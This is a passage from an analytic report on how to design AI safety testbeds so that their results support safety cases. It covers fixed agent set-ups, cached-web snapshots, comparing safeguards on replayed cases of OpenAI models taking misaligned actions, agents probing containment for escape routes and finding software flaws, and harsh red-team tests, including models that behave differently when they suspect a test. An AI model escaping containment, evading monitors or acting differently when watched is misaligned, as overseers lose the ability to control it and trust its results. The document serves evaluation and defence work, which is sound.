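Testers have to decide what they are comparing before they decide what to vary. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on the same test. The gap reflects the models in that set-up if the same software runs both, but it reflects two complete agents if each model has its own specially tuned software. To find out whether either result is robust, testers have to repeat the comparison under different conditions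 they announced in advance.

Zhu and colleagues liken a fixed set-up to a wind tunnel, where engineers can compare two wings fairly but cannot guarantee how either will fly in untested conditions. For most safety cases about deployment, the right thing to test is the complete agent, including its tools, memory and instructions. If the company later changes any of these, it needs an argument that the old result still applies. Announcing the test conditions in advance makes it harder for a developer to report only the environments in which its agent did well.

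The same approach could make up for some of the realism lost by using a cached web. Zhu and his co-authors suggest testing an agent on several snapshots from different times as well as on the live web. The snapshots would show whether the agent's conduct depends on particular pages, but only live access can show how it behaves towards people who respond to it. An accurate copy of one workplace is still better than dozens of dissimilar offices for supporting a claim about that workplace, such as a company's false alarm rate.

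### Comparing safeguards and finding faults

A testbed can show that one safeguard is better than another without giving accurate rates. OpenAI made this kind of comparison after seeing a model take misaligned actions while staff were using it. The company replayed a small set of the environments where this had happened, with new safeguards in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity.

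Using the same environments makes the comparison fairer, since both sets of safeguards face much the same difficulties. But OpenAI had chosen environments where it already knew of misconduct, so the result does not show how well the new safeguards would catch a kind of misconduct that nobody had noticed. One set of safeguards might also benefit more than the other from a flaw in the testbed, as the one-byte detector benefited from a flaw in DARPA's simulated network.

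Singh and colleagues describe SIMPLER, a robotics method that tests a simulator by running robot-control programs on matching real and simulated tasks and checking whether they rank in the same order. Developers could do the same with monitors, using ordinary mistakes that have occurred in production. If the rankings matched, developers could have some confidence in the testbed's rankings, although a monitor that is good at spotting mistakes may be poor at spotting deliberate sabotage.

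Testbeds are also useful for finding faults, because one genuine example proves that a fault exists. When OpenAI's models tested its new containment, they found flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel. OpenAI sent fixes to the affected projects, which could help other organisations that run the same software even if their networks are nothing like OpenAI's.

A search that finds no flaws is weaker evidence than one that finds some. According to Constantin, OpenAI said that its agents found no easy way to escape that its monitors would miss. The company expects future models to find flaws it does not yet know about, so a safety case that relies on this result will need new evidence as models improve.

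### When a harsh test is conservative

A test is conservative for a particular claim if its errors make a system look less safe than it is. OpenAI made one of its containment tests deliberately harsh. According to *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, researchers built a copy of the environment and assumed its inner defences and monitoring had already failed. They gave the agents internal documentation and tested whether the outer restrictions would hold.

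Users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, disagreed about whether this was fair. One complained that OpenAI had handed over all the tools and then pretended to be surprised. Another thought a test of defences should favour the attacker.

The second user is right if the test is meant to show that the outer restrictions are strong, because restrictions that hold against an agent with these advantages should also hold against a similar agent without them. The first user's objection matters if someone treats a failure in this test as a failure of the whole system, because a real agent would first have to get past the inner defences.

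Suppose, for example, that the inner defences fail in 1% of attempts, and that the outer restrictions then fail 20% of the time. Both fail in 0.2% of attempts, so 20% would be a very conservative estimate of the whole system's failure rate. But a developer can use the 0.2% figure only with evidence for the 1%. The developer must also have measured the 20% with agents as capable as those that would get past the inner defences, since such agents are probably better than average at defeating the outer restrictions too.

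Making a test harsher does not always make it conservative, because the change can affect how the agent or the reviewers behave and make the system look safer. The last column lists possible effects that a developer would need to check.

| Harsh condition | Conservative for the claim that | Possibly too favourable for the claim that |
|---|---|---|
| The red team knows how the safeguards work | The safeguards would stop a less informed attacker with the same skill and time | They would stop a more skilled or patient attacker |
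| The agent faces extreme temptation or pressure | It would behave at least as well in routine work, if it believes the test is real | It would behave well in routine work, if the pressure makes it suspect a test |
| The red team tries to cause as much damage as possible | Staff could repair a smaller amount of damage | The monitor would notice small, inconspicuous harm |
| Many sessions contain sabotage | Reviewers could handle a smaller number of real cases | They would stay alert when sabotage is rare |

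The second row is a practical concern, because some models behaved worse in Ahlqvist and colleagues' less blunt audits, though GPT-5.5 behaved better.

Removing safeguards can also have mixed effects. In the evaluations that led to the compromise of outside systems, OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test their full hacking ability. This was a conservative way to test whether the models lacked that ability, but it could not show how often models with normal safeguards would compromise outside systems.

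A developer can partly check whether a harsh test is conservative by running milder versions of it. If the agent causes harm more often when the pressure is lower or the opportunity is less obvious, its rate of harm in the harsh version is not an upper bound on its rate in ordinary work.
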